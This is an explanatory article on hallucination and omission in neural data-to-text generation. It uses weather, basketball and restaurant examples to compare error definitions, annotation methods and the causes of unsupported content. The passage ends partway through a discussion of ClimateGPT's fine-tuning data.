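# Hallucination and omission in neural text generation: causes and measurement

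## How a neural system turns data into a report

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of prose from structured input such as a table, a set of facts or a series of measurements. It is part of natural language generation, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how computers can write, and is used to write match reports, financial summaries, notes on hospital patients and weather forecasts. Weather forecasts are among the oldest uses, and Reiter (2024), in the textbook *Natural Language Generation*, dates the first forecast-writing system in regular operation to 1992.

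That system worked by rules. Most newer ones are built around a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula. A training procedure sets the formula's adjustable numbers, called weights, using examples. Such networks write fluently but are prone to two errors that researchers call hallucination and omission. Hallucination is stating something that the input does not support, and omission is leaving out something that the reader needed.

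### A table goes in, two sentences come out

MeteoGalicia, the weather agency of Galicia in north-western Spain, describes each day's sky in a table. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, worked with ten years of these tables. Each has 32 rows, one for every zone of the region, and three columns for morning, afternoon and night, which makes 96 cells. A cell holds one of 20 permitted values, such as "clear", "fog banks" or "weak showers". Here are the entries for three of the zones on one day, turned so that each zone has a column:

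| Time of day | Deza | Mariña Occidental | Mariña Oriental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | weak showers | weak showers | weak showers |
| Afternoon | showers | showers | showers |
| Night | sunny intervals | weak showers | weak showers |

A report on these entries might read: "Weak showers in the morning will strengthen in the afternoon. They will ease at night, with clear spells in Deza." To turn nine cells into these two sentences, the writer had to decide which parts of the input to mention, which is called content selection, and how to word them. Wording involves more than copying. "Sunny intervals" would be wrong at night, so the writer used "clear spells" instead. Selection matters much more when the input is all 96 cells, since the agency's own meteorologists average 186 characters per description.

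### The pipeline

The older way to automate this work is to give each decision its own module and run the modules in order. Reiter divides this pipeline into five stages and illustrates them with a simple report to a driver whose car logs its speed every second on roads with a limit of 30.

The first stage finds patterns in the numbers, in this case two stretches of speeding on King Street and one on St Machar Drive. It treats a single reading of 30 in the middle of a faster stretch as noise. The second stage interprets the patterns by grouping the two King Street stretches into one cluster with two incidents. The third selects and orders the content, keeping the King Street cluster and dropping St Machar Drive as less important. The fourth chooses the words, such as "twice" for the two incidents. The fifth applies grammar and punctuation to produce "You sped twice on King Street."

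Every stage produces output that a person can read. If the driver's employer asks why the report omits St Machar Drive, a developer can see in the third stage's output where the incident was dropped, trace the omission to a deliberate rule, and lower the importance threshold if the employer wants.

For simple tasks, a program can use a template, which is a sentence with gaps that it fills from the data. Templates can also include conditions. In Reiter's basketball example, the verb is "destroyed" if the winning margin is 20 points or more, and otherwise a form of "defeat". Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, credit such systems with "built-in faithfulness" because the names and numbers come straight from the input. However, people have to write the templates, which seldom suit more than one subject and tend to produce stiff prose.

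Readers can also misunderstand a text whose values are correct. In SumTime, an earlier project on weather forecasts, Reiter's group examined what five forecasters meant by the phrase "by evening". One used it to mean six o'clock in 30 of 47 cases, and another used it to mean midnight in 80 of 91. The group had learned its rules for time phrases from those forecasters' texts, but people could read the rules, so the developers could find the ambiguous phrases and remove them.

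### One token at a time

An end-to-end neural system has no separate stages for selecting content and putting it into words. It turns the table directly into text, and any selection and wording happen inside the network, without a readable plan that a developer could inspect. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in a short overview also titled *Natural Language Generation*, write that rule-based systems tend to be correct but not always fluent, while neural systems tend to be fluent but not always correct.

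The network predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, for instance 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The system picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and computes new probabilities for the token after that. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

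To make the text depend on a table, the developer writes the table out as a string of tokens and puts it in front. The probability of a whole report is then a product with one factor per token:

P(report | table) = P(w₁ | table) × P(w₂ | w₁, table) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, table) × …

Each factor depends on the table and also on the words that the system has already produced.

The weights come from training on pairs, each made up of an input and a reference text that a person wrote for it. González-Corbelle and colleagues had 3,033 such pairs, all with descriptions by meteorologists, and used 70 per cent of them for training. Their network learned to write sentences with gaps, which a second model filled with weather terms. The usual procedure goes through the reference text token by token and computes a penalty for each token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. The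 penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

Good training pairs are expensive to produce. For a system that answers questions about the weather, Facebook had people write and check 25,000 examples by hand. Even that is too few to teach a network a language from scratch, so the company fine-tuned an existing model, which means it took a network already trained on large amounts of general text and continued training it on the weather pairs. The system also still relied on older technology. Other components chose the content, the network only put it into words, and a rule-based system supplied the answer instead when a checking tool flagged a possible error.

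A large language model can write a forecast without being trained on pairs of data and text. It has already learned to predict the next token from a very large body of text and has been further trained to follow instructions, so a user can paste in the data and ask for a forecast. This request, called the prompt, may include a few finished examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting), and neither changes the model's weights. Reiter tried this with ChatGPT in 2023, pasting in records of time, wind, precipitation and temperature. The model returned a readable forecast with winds of 9 to 12 km/h, "occasionally gusting higher", although the data had no field for gusts.

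Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on five kinds of data, using another language model to count the errors. On weather data, GPT-4.1 made 0.76 errors per text with prompting alone. Qwen3-32B, an open model, made 2.53 when prompted and 1.86 after fine-tuning on about 40,000 pairs of facts and sentences, none of them weather reports. The same fine-tuning raised the smallest Qwen model's errors from 6.10 to 16.66 per text. These models date from 2025 and stronger ones have followed, so the absolute figures will be out of date. The ranking of the tasks may last longer. Weather was the hardest of the five for every system except GPT-4.1.

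Texts paired with data are still used to test systems, even where nobody trains on them. *AFDBench* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) matches 7,732 discussions by American forecasters with forecast data for this purpose.

### Choosing the words

The network outputs only probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding turns them into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. This is quick, but a good first step can lead to a poor sentence. Suppose that after "Skies will be" the network gives "cloudy" a probability of 0.5 and "partly" 0.4. The most probable next token after "cloudy" is "with", at 0.3, while after "partly" it is "cloudy", at 0.9. Greedy decoding produces "cloudy with", which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and misses "partly cloudy", at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

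Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished texts at each step and extending them all. With a beam of two, both openings would be kept after the first step, and "partly cloudy" would rank first after the second. The forecast would change even though the table and the network stayed the same. The Galician system used a beam of four. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says that beam search suits tasks where output length is fairly predictable, such as translation and summarisation, but works poorly for dialogue and stories. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems mostly no longer use it.

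Such systems instead sample, drawing the next token at random in proportion to its probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 turns up about once in fifty draws, and the same table can yield a different report on each run. To control the randomness, developers can restrict the draw to the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling), or to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, typically between 0.9 and 0.95 (top-p sampling). They can also adjust the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more equal when raised. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most probable tokens, until near zero the result is the same as greedy decoding.

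None of these procedures checks the chosen word against the table, so the table can affect the choice only through the probabilities.

### Hail in Galicia

For the day shown above, the Galician system produced a fluent, plausible sentence. It forecast cloudy skies and intermittent showers, "occasionally stormy and accompanied by hail", and said the showers would be more frequent in the morning. The meteorologist's reference text for the same table was "Skies will remain partly cloudy with showers, more frequent in the west." The table contains no hail, although forecasters could have entered it as one of the 20 permitted values. The timing also looks doubtful, because the stronger showers fall in the afternoon in the three zones above, so any support for "more frequent in the morning" would have to come from the other 29 zones.

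González-Corbelle and colleagues showed the sentence to a meteorologist, who rated the mention of hail as acceptable. He explained that occasional hail is a real possibility in some places when it rains across the whole region.

His answer illustrates the difference between faithfulness, which is a text's agreement with its input, and factuality, which is its agreement with the world, whatever the input contains. The mention of hail was unfaithful, as anyone could tell from the table without knowing any meteorology. The table can't establish whether it was factual. Neither can the meteorologist's rating, because he judged only that hail was plausible, and nobody checked whether any fell.

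A report can also be faithful to its data and still be false. Babytalk, a rule-based system that Reiter helped to build, summarised the records of newborn babies in intensive care. When a baby kicked, a sensor could lose contact with the skin, and the recorded heart rate would drop to zero. A report that the heart had stopped would have been faithful to the recording but false, so Babytalk had to filter out such readings before it wrote anything. Weather tables call for similar caution because they are predictions, and a report that is faithful to a wrong forecast will also be wrong.

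### Measuring the errors

Most studies of methods for detecting these errors score the methods by precision and recall. Precision is the share of a checker's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags. If a batch of weather reports contains ten unsupported statements and a checker flags eight statements, six of them correctly, its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67, and is high only if both are high.

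These scores depend on knowing which statements are real errors. Human annotators usually decide this, and they don't always agree. Inter-annotator agreement measures how far they give the same labels to the same items. The simplest version is a percentage, but James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that it overstates agreement when one label is much more common than the other. If two people each mark ten of 100 sentences as wrong, and five of those are the same, they agree on 90 sentences. But two people who each marked ten at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When annotators underline passages instead of labelling whole sentences,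 researchers often treat one person's marks as the right answers and compute the other's F1 against them.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, as kappa does, but allows for more than two. Song and colleagues had three people check generated texts. Alpha was 0.81 for plainly incorrect facts, but the three agreed far less on which statements were misleading and on which could not be checked against the data.

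## What counts as a hallucination and what counts as an omission

Whether the hail in the Galician forecast counts as an error depends on whether a researcher counts unsupported statements or false ones. The error rate therefore depends on which definition the researcher uses.

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, compared three of them on a short example. The input gives three facts: a place is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its prices are low. "An affordable Italian restaurant" expresses all three. Van Deemter then considered four flawed descriptions:

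- "an Italian restaurant"
- "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant"
- "a veggie restaurant"
- "an affordable Norwegian restaurant"

### All the facts and only the facts

*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) defines a text as correct if it mentions all of the input facts and nothing else. It defines hallucination and omission through entailment, the relation in which one statement must be true if another is. A text contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if some fact in the input does not follow from the text.

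One example starts from two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." This sentence contains an omission, because a reader could not infer from it that Blue Spice is a pub. It also contains a hallucination, because the two facts do not imply that children are welcome.

By this test, "an Italian restaurant" has only an omission, the price, and "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" has only a hallucination. The remaining two descriptions have both, and the definition is too coarse to distinguish them. A veggie restaurant could still be a cheap Italian one, so that description goes beyond the data without conflicting with them. The Norwegian description does conflict with the data, assuming that a restaurant has one cuisine.

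The definition is attractive because software can apply it, and Dušek and Kasner built a detector on it from an existing entailment model. It also treats omission as the reverse of hallucination, which makes sense only if the system was supposed to express every fact it was given. Dušek and Kasner note in a footnote that the two-way check suits tasks without content selection. If a system has to choose among the facts, a developer can either check only for hallucinations or supply the list of chosen facts and check the text against that. Without such a list, the test would find omissions in almost every description that MeteoGalicia's own meteorologists wrote.

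### Contradicted or merely unsupported

Many researchers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but they do not all define the two in the same way. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes them by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites this work as a basis for its own categories but words them differently. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

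The change of wording moves real cases from one category to the other. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a system summarized a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article named Sadiq Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival, but the summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues class this error as intrinsic because the system combined terms from the article into a claim that the article does not support. The error is extrinsic under the wording of Ji and colleagues because the article does not contradict the claim either.

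Ji and colleagues also give examples from basketball reports. If the table gives Houston's record as 18 wins and 5 losses, a report of "18-4" is an intrinsic hallucination. "Houston has won two straight games and six of their last seven" is extrinsic, because the table doesn't list the sequence of results needed to check it. Under these categories, "Norwegian" in the restaurant example is intrinsic and "veggie" is extrinsic, a distinction that Dušek and Kasner's labels don't make. But the two veggie descriptions now get the same label, although one keeps the cuisine and the price and the other omits both. "An Italian restaurant" gets no label, because the scheme has no category for omission.

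It can also be unclear whether an input contradicts a statement or just doesn't cover it. The Galician forecasters could have entered hail in their table but did not. If "showers" in a cell means showers and nothing else, a forecast of hail contradicts the table. If forecasters simply enter the most typical weather for the period, hail is still possible and the forecast is only unsupported. Whatever the definition of hallucination, someone has to decide what the table means before anyone can label the errors.

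Maynez and colleagues call an unsupported statement a factual hallucination if it is true. For example, one system's summary of the Goldsmith article dated the election to 2016, which is correct but appears nowhere in the article. The journalist who wrote the reference summary had also included the year. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they improve the summary, but note that researchers have no consensus on this. Ji and colleagues report that tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarisation and data-to-text generation, and higher in open-ended dialogue, where a system also has to keep the user engaged.

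To find out how often the additions were true, Maynez and colleagues collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four from neural systems and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators marked every passage that the article did not support. Between 73 and 79 per cent of each system's summaries contained at least one word that all three had marked as a hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63 to 72 per cent of each system's summaries, and intrinsic ones in 17 to 20 per cent. Of the journalists' summaries, 77 per cent contained a hallucination, but only 7 per cent contained an intrinsic one.

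Annotators then checked the marked system summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google. For the best system, 26.9 per cent of summaries were faithful and another 7.8 per cent were unfaithful but true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. All three annotators had to agree that a summary was true, so the "wrong" ones include some that were only disputed. The systems are also old and weak by current standards. The result for the journalists' summaries is less dated. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these summaries were true and did not check them, but the summaries look about as bad as the machines' when only unsupported content is counted.

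### Marking the mistakes one by one

A developer who knows only that a report contains an extrinsic hallucination cannot tell whether the system got a score, a player or a verb wrong. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had people mark and classify each mistake in a basketball report. The examples below come from a report they pieced together from the output of several systems, about the Memphis Grizzlies' win over the Phoenix Suns.

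| Category | Marked text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect number | "59" | The Grizzlies scored 46 in the first half |
| Incorrect name (including places and days) | "Monday" | The game was on Wednesday |
| Incorrect word | "leading" | Another player had the most points for the team |
| Context error | "Isaiah Thomas added" | He did score 15 points, but for the other team |
| Not checkable | "averaging 19 points on the season so far" | The sources give no average for that point in the season |
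| Other | (a last resort) | Anything that fits nowhere else |

Thomson and Reiter count a statement as an error if it is untrue in the world, whatever the system's input contained. In one of their examples, a system writes that the Suns' next game will be away against the Boston Celtics. The system had no data on the next game, so the sentence is "pure hallucination", but it is not an error if the Suns were about to play in Boston. They chose this definition partly because it fits what users want, and partly because people who follow basketball can check a claim on the statistics sites they already know, without finding out what data each system had.

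The annotators came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Candidates first annotated a report whose errors Thomson and Reiter already knew, and passed if they found at least 70 per cent of them. Of the 18 people who took this test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and four passed. Three of those who passed then each annotated all 21 reports, highlighting every error they found, choosing its category and supplying a correction. Thomson and Reiter merged the three versions by majority opinion. Each report cost about $30 in wages and fees and took half an hour of the researchers' time.

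The reports came from three neural systems published between 2017 and 2020, seven from each, and averaged 289 words. They contained 418 errors, or about 20 per report. These included 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names, 80 wrong words, 19 context errors, six uncheckable statements and three other errors. The annotators reached no majority on the category of the remaining 21. Thomson and Reiter estimated that publishable sports stories would need fewer than one error per story, and that reports supporting medical decisions would need fewer than one error per thousand reports.

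The three annotators agreed well on the categories, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.79. All three agreed on 124 of the 184 number errors but on only 29 of the 80 word errors. Most disagreements arose because one annotator had left something unmarked, and when Thomson and Reiter checked these cases, they usually found a real error that the annotator had missed.

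Annotators also disagreed about which words in a sentence were wrong. Suppose a report says Lou Williams had 30 points and 6 rebounds, when he had 14 and 1 and Solomon Hill had 30 and 6. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose whichever version had fewer errors, but this rule is hard to follow when a sentence is badly garbled. In a follow-up, *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) describe a sentence about a player called "Dwyane Dragic", who did not exist. Annotators could not tell from the system's output which player, if any, was intended. One took the sentence to be about Goran Dragić and marked seven errors, while another took it to be about Lou Williams and marked nine.

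The follow-up covered 90 reports from the same three systems and found averages of 24.3, 18.8 and 16.8 errors per report. Working alone with the statistics at hand, each annotator found between 82 and 87 per cent of the errors confirmed by a second check, and so missed more than one in eight. Any two annotators together found at least 95 per cent.

Thomson and colleagues then applied almost the same procedure to 40 reports by human writers, expecting very few errors. They found 63, about 1.6 per report, including one that gave a player's 34 minutes as 43. The human reports also averaged 3.25 uncheckable statements each, about three times as many as the neural reports. The writers had first-hand information and knew the teams' history, so these statements had a basis outside the data. The same statements would be hallucinations if a neural system generated them from its table alone.

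None of the six categories covers missing content. Thomson and colleagues explain that a 300-word text cannot convey 1,000 data points, so omission in Dušek and Kasner's sense is inevitable. They treat the choice of what to include as content selection, separate from accuracy. "An Italian restaurant" would therefore not be marked as an error. "Veggie" would be an incorrect word, or possibly not checkable. For "Norwegian", van Deemter lists no category but suggests in a footnote that it could be an incorrect name, because it derives from "Norway". The word is hard to classify because the categories describe which part of the sentence is wrong rather than how the sentence relates to the data.

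### Five relations between a text and its data

Van Deemter's own proposal keeps entailment in both directions from Dušek and Kasner and adds contradiction from Ji and colleagues. Writing A ⊨ B for "B follows from A", and assuming that neither the input nor the text contradicts itself, there are five possibilities:

- **Matched:** input ⊨ text and text ⊨ input.
- **Too weak:** input ⊨ text, but the input does not follow from the text.
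- **Too strong:** text ⊨ input, but the text does not follow from the input.
- **Independent:** neither follows from the other, and both could be true.
- **Contradictory:** neither follows from the other, and input ⊨ not-text, so they cannot both be true.

The four restaurant descriptions fall into four categories: "an Italian restaurant" is too weak, "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" is too strong, "a veggie restaurant" is independent, and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" is contradictory.

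Numbers work the same way. Suppose that the input for a weather report specifies only that the temperature is above 22 degrees.

| Text | Follows from the input? | Does the input follow from it? | Can both be true? | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "above 21" | yes | no | yes | too weak |
| "above 23" | no | yes | yes | too strong |
| "below 25" | no | no | yes | independent |
| "below 22" | no | no | no | contradictory |

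If the input gives a temperature above 22 degrees, "above 21" is safe to write because any temperature above 22 is also above 21. But it loses information, since 21.5 degrees would fit the text and not the input. "Above 23" adds information, since it would be false at 22.5 degrees, which the input allows. "Below 25" partly overlaps with the input, since 24 degrees fits both, 26 fits only the input and 20 fits only the text. No temperature fits both "below 22" and the input.

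Dušek and Kasner would label "above 21" an omission, "above 23" a hallucination, and "below 25" and "below 22" both. Ji and colleagues would find no hallucination in "above 21", an extrinsic hallucination in "above 23" and "below 25", and an intrinsic one in "below 22". Van Deemter assumes that all four would be incorrect numbers under Thomson and Reiter's scheme, but their instructions suggest otherwise, because annotators mark only what is untrue in the world. If the thermometer reads 24, "below 22" is the only error. If it reads 26, "below 25" is also an error, even though the text and the input haven't changed.

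Van Deemter also allows for texts that are faulty whatever the input. A tautology, such as "It will rain or it will not", follows from any input, so it counts as too weak. A self-contradictory text, such as van Deemter's "veggie steak restaurant", counts as too strong, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the input. Van Deemter gives each case its own subcategory, so a nonsensical sentence is not counted together with one that merely adds a detail.

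The result is a more precise description of faithfulness. As van Deemter points out, it does not cover factuality, because the analysis compares the text only with the input, not with the world.

### Warm days and wall-to-wall sunshine

Entailment suits temperatures with a clear cut-off, but forecasts also contain phrases like "a warm day". Van Deemter thought in 2024 that the entailment software of the time might well be unable to judge whether "It's a warm day" follows from "above 22 degrees". Software has improved a great deal since then, but a better model cannot settle a question on which competent speakers disagree. One SumTime forecaster usually used "by evening" to mean midnight, while another usually meant 6 p.m. If a table has rain starting at 9 p.m., "rain by evening" follows from it for the first forecaster but not for the second. Thomson and Reiter met the same problem with "frontcourt",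 which means two players to some basketball fans and three to others. They gave annotators a glossary, but people who already had a meaning in mind did not always look the word up.

Metaphors are also hard to classify. On a sunny day, a forecaster may promise "wall-to-wall sunshine". Taken literally, the phrase has no support in any weather table, so a narrow analysis could class it as independent of the input. But readers understand it to mean a sunny day, which makes it matched. Van Deemter therefore applies the test to what a sentence communicates in its context, and not just to its literal meaning. The same principle covers Thomson and Reiter's context errors. "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" is literally true, but after a sentence about the Grizzlies it wrongly implies that he played for them. Under this approach, the classification no longer rests on logic alone, because annotators have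 to judge what a sentence communicates, and they may disagree.

Some added statements are very likely given the data but do not strictly follow from it. Thomson and Reiter mention a system that has data showing the Memphis Grizzlies were playing at home and writes that the game took place in Memphis. This is nearly always true, but teams occasionally play a home game abroad. A strict entailment test always counts the statement as a hallucination, while Thomson and Reiter's rule counts it as an error only if the game was elsewhere. They prefer their rule partly because it does not discourage inference, which they think provides much of the value a written summary adds to a table. For medical reports, they suggest marking such inferences with a word like "probably".

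Van Deemter faced the same question in a pilot study in which experts applied the five relations to advertisements. Some of the texts added claims that the data did not support, such as "This place has a family-friendly atmosphere". The experts were encouraged to overlook these because nobody could easily prove them false in court. Van Deemter acknowledges that this means judging whether the text is likely to be true rather than whether it follows from the input.

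The Galician hail example would be doubtful even under the more lenient standard, because the meteorologist said hail was possible, not likely. "A risk of hail" would have been closer to his explanation, although the table would not have supported that either.

The five relations also show only whether information is missing or added, not how much. "Above 21" and "above minus 40" are both too weak, though the second is useless as a forecast. "A Norwegian restaurant" is in the same category as "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", even though it also omits the price. The logic also can't identify a change of subject. Given the restaurant data, "The cat is on the mat" and "a veggie restaurant" are both classed as independent of the input.

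How much an error matters depends on the subject, so van Deemter treats the logical categories as a general layer to which each application adds its own distinctions. Numerical errors of the same size can differ in seriousness. Thomson and colleagues point out that if a basketball player had nine rebounds, reporting ten may be worse than reporting eight, because ten is the threshold for a "double-double", a common measure of a good performance. Similarly, if the data for a weather forecast give 1 degree, writing "minus 1" is a worse mistake than writing "3", although both are two degrees out, because only "minus 1" wrongly indicates frost.

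### Texts that are meant to leave things out

The largest limitation concerns omission. Van Deemter states that the full analysis applies only if the system has to express all the information in its input. A summary should follow from its source, so the test for hallucination still works. The test for omission, which checks whether the source follows from the output, needs what van Deemter calls "nontrivial modification", because only the most important content has to follow from a summary.

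A regional weather report is a summary in this sense. Any readable description of the 96 Galician cells leaves some of them out, so even the best possible report is too weak. If the system adds hail that is not in the input, the report becomes independent rather than too strong, because the input still does not follow from it. In practice, "matched" and "too strong" would stay empty for whole reports, and nearly every report would be too weak, independent or contradictory. A report that omits one unimportant zone would also fall into the same category as one that omits a storm.

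Two adjustments make the scheme usable again. To find hallucinations, an evaluator can split the report into single statements and check whether the table supports each one, contradicts it or does neither. To find omissions, Dušek and Kasner suggest replacing the full input with the selected facts and checking whether each fact follows from the report. If the selected facts for the three zones described earlier were showers in the afternoon and clearer skies in Deza at night, a report that mentions only the showers has one omission, and the other cells it leaves out do not count.

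Omissions from a pipeline system's output can be identified by comparing the text with the system's record of the facts it selected. For an end-to-end system, somebody has to decide what the text should have contained, and there may be no single answer. Thomson and colleagues write that there are many correct ways to tell the story of a basketball game and "no exact set of facts that should be included". An omission rate for such texts therefore measures a system against somebody's view of what was important. Van Deemter adds that an omission can mislead, as when a forecast doesn't mention a hurricane and people assume that none is coming.

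### More categories, and more disagreement

As language models took on more tasks, researchers added categories. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines 11 categories. The first seven concern faithfulness and the last four factuality.

| What the text conflicts with | Categories |
|---|---|
| The instruction | wrong type of task; unmet requirement, such as length or format |
| The input | contradiction; baseless information; omission |
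| Itself | internal contradiction; incoherent or repetitive structure |
| Established facts | wrong single fact; wrong combination of facts |
| Anything verifiable | invented entity; invented claim about a real entity |

Several of these correspond to van Deemter's relations. Baseless information makes a text too strong, omission makes it too weak, and both kinds of contradiction have direct equivalents. The added categories are mostly errors that a reader could not find by comparing the text with the input, such as answering in the wrong format or inventing a quotation from a real person.

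Xu and colleagues count omission as a type of hallucination, which no scheme described so far does. They limit it to tasks that require a complete account of the input. They class summarisation as a task that condenses the input, and data-to-text generation as one that should reflect it without "adding, omitting or altering any details". That requirement is right for a sentence about two facts, but not for a regional forecast, which is both data-to-text generation and a summary. Omission also appears elsewhere in their list, because their definition of a wrong combination of facts includes leaving out key details.

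Xu and colleagues trained models to assign these categories and tested them on 2,248 texts, half of them with a single planted error. GPT-4o made most of these errors by altering a correct text to fit a given category. Two of the researchers checked each one and agreed in 81 per cent of cases. Only 66 per cent of the errors fitted their category without further editing. The main model, with 14 billion weights, distinguished faulty texts from correct ones 89 per cent of the time. Its F1 was 0.85 for baseless information and 0.71 for both omission and contradiction of the input, but only 0.36 for wrong single facts and 0.27 for wrong combinations, often because it detected no error. Giving it relevant passages from Wikipedia raised its F1 for wrong combinations to 0.52. Real texts would be harder, since they can contain several errors at once and those errors were not created to match a definition.

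Huidrom's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, which builds on surveys with Anya Belz, compares 15 error schemes published between 2012 and 2022. Ten are for machine translation, three for summarisation and two for data-to-text generation. The schemes have between five and 45 error types, arranged in one to five levels. One scheme puts additions and omissions into a single category. Huidrom concludes that most schemes are specific to a task or subject, which makes results from different schemes difficult to compare. Because the thesis compares the schemes' definitions and structure, it does not show how much their error counts would differ on the same set of reports.

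Huidrom's alternative defines three basic errors by how an editor would fix them. An omission needs something added, an addition needs something removed, and a substitution needs something replaced. Extrinsic hallucinations mostly become additions, and intrinsic ones become substitutions. Huidrom specifies that a substitution is not an omission combined with an addition, which affects how many errors are counted. If the input is "above 22" and the report has "below 22", an editor would make one replacement, so there is one error. Dušek and Kasner label the same sentence as having both a hallucination and an omission, which makes two errors.

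## Why models add content that the data do not support

Unsupported content has four main explanations. The reference texts may contain it, the model may have learned it from other text, an early word in the output may lead to it, or the model may be guessing. A single unsupported mention of hail could have several of these causes.

### Reference texts that say more than their inputs

A network learns from whatever the reference texts contain, and some of the Galician references mention hail that is not in the table. Suppose that hail appears in one in five references for days with heavy showers, and never in the tables. A network that gives hail a probability of 1 per cent on those days has an average training penalty of 0.2 × 4.61 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.93. Raising the probability to 20 per cent reduces the average penalty to 0.50, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the network to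 mention hail about as often as the writers did, although nothing in the table indicates when to do so.

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, trained the same systems on original and cleaned data to test the effect of such mismatches. They used a collection of restaurant descriptions by crowd workers, who had often left facts out or changed them. For example, one worker described a riverside coffee shop as being in the city centre. Dušek and colleagues kept the texts and corrected the data, using a script that searched each text for phrases expressing any of eight attributes, such as price or area. A manual check of 200 corrected pairs found mistakes in 39.

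The error rate is the number of added, missing and wrong values divided by the number of values in the input. These are the results for TGen, a neural system that generates several candidate texts and picks the one that best matches the input:

| Training data | Added (%) | Missing (%) | Wrong (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 4.27 |
| Only additions corrected | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.00 | 3.09 |
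| Only omissions corrected | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Both corrected | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Cleaning removed 97 per cent of the errors, but nearly all of them were omissions. Additions were rare from the start, partly because the test inputs already contained an average of 6.91 of the eight attributes. The script also could not count invented details outside those eight, such as a sea view. On a second test set with corrected inputs, correcting only the additions in the training data reduced additions in the output from 0.40 to 0.05 per cent. This supports the explanation that models learn to add content from training texts that do the same, though both rates are very small. Cleaning helped a second network, SC-LSTM, much less. Its errors fell only from 32 to 29 per cent of values, and its additions rose.

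Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*, cleaned the same collection without handwritten search patterns. They trained a model to read the attributes from each text, retrained it repeatedly on its most confident readings, and used it to relabel the whole collection. A basic generator trained on the original pairs produced a faulty text for 69.37 per cent of the test inputs, although the count printed beside that figure works out to 59 per cent. After relabelling, the rate was 2.07 per cent.

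Despite the paper's title, this measure counts only missing and conflicting values. Human judges, who also counted additions, found that omissions fell from 50.65 to 3.36 per cent and additions only from 4.03 to 2.69. The difference comes from the data. In the original pairs the judges examined, the reference omitted a value in 24 per cent of cases and contradicted one in 4 per cent, but never added one. A network can't learn to add attributes from references that rarely add them, so the two restaurant experiments are much better evidence about omission than about hallucination.

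The fault also isn't limited to neural networks. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a system that extracted its templates automatically from the restaurant texts. Its coverage was below average, probably because it had copied some of the errors in those texts.

Fine-tuning examples can train a model to add content that its input does not support. Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025), in *Listen to the Context*, studied ClimateGPT, a language model specialised in climate science that answers questions using passages found by a search system. They found that these passages supported only 30 per cent of the claims in its answers, and traced the problem to its fine-tuning examples. Non-experts had written many of the answers in those examples and listed web pages as sources, and a program had later picked out extracts to serve as the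 input. For open-ended questions, these extracts supported only 43 per cent of the claims in the answers.

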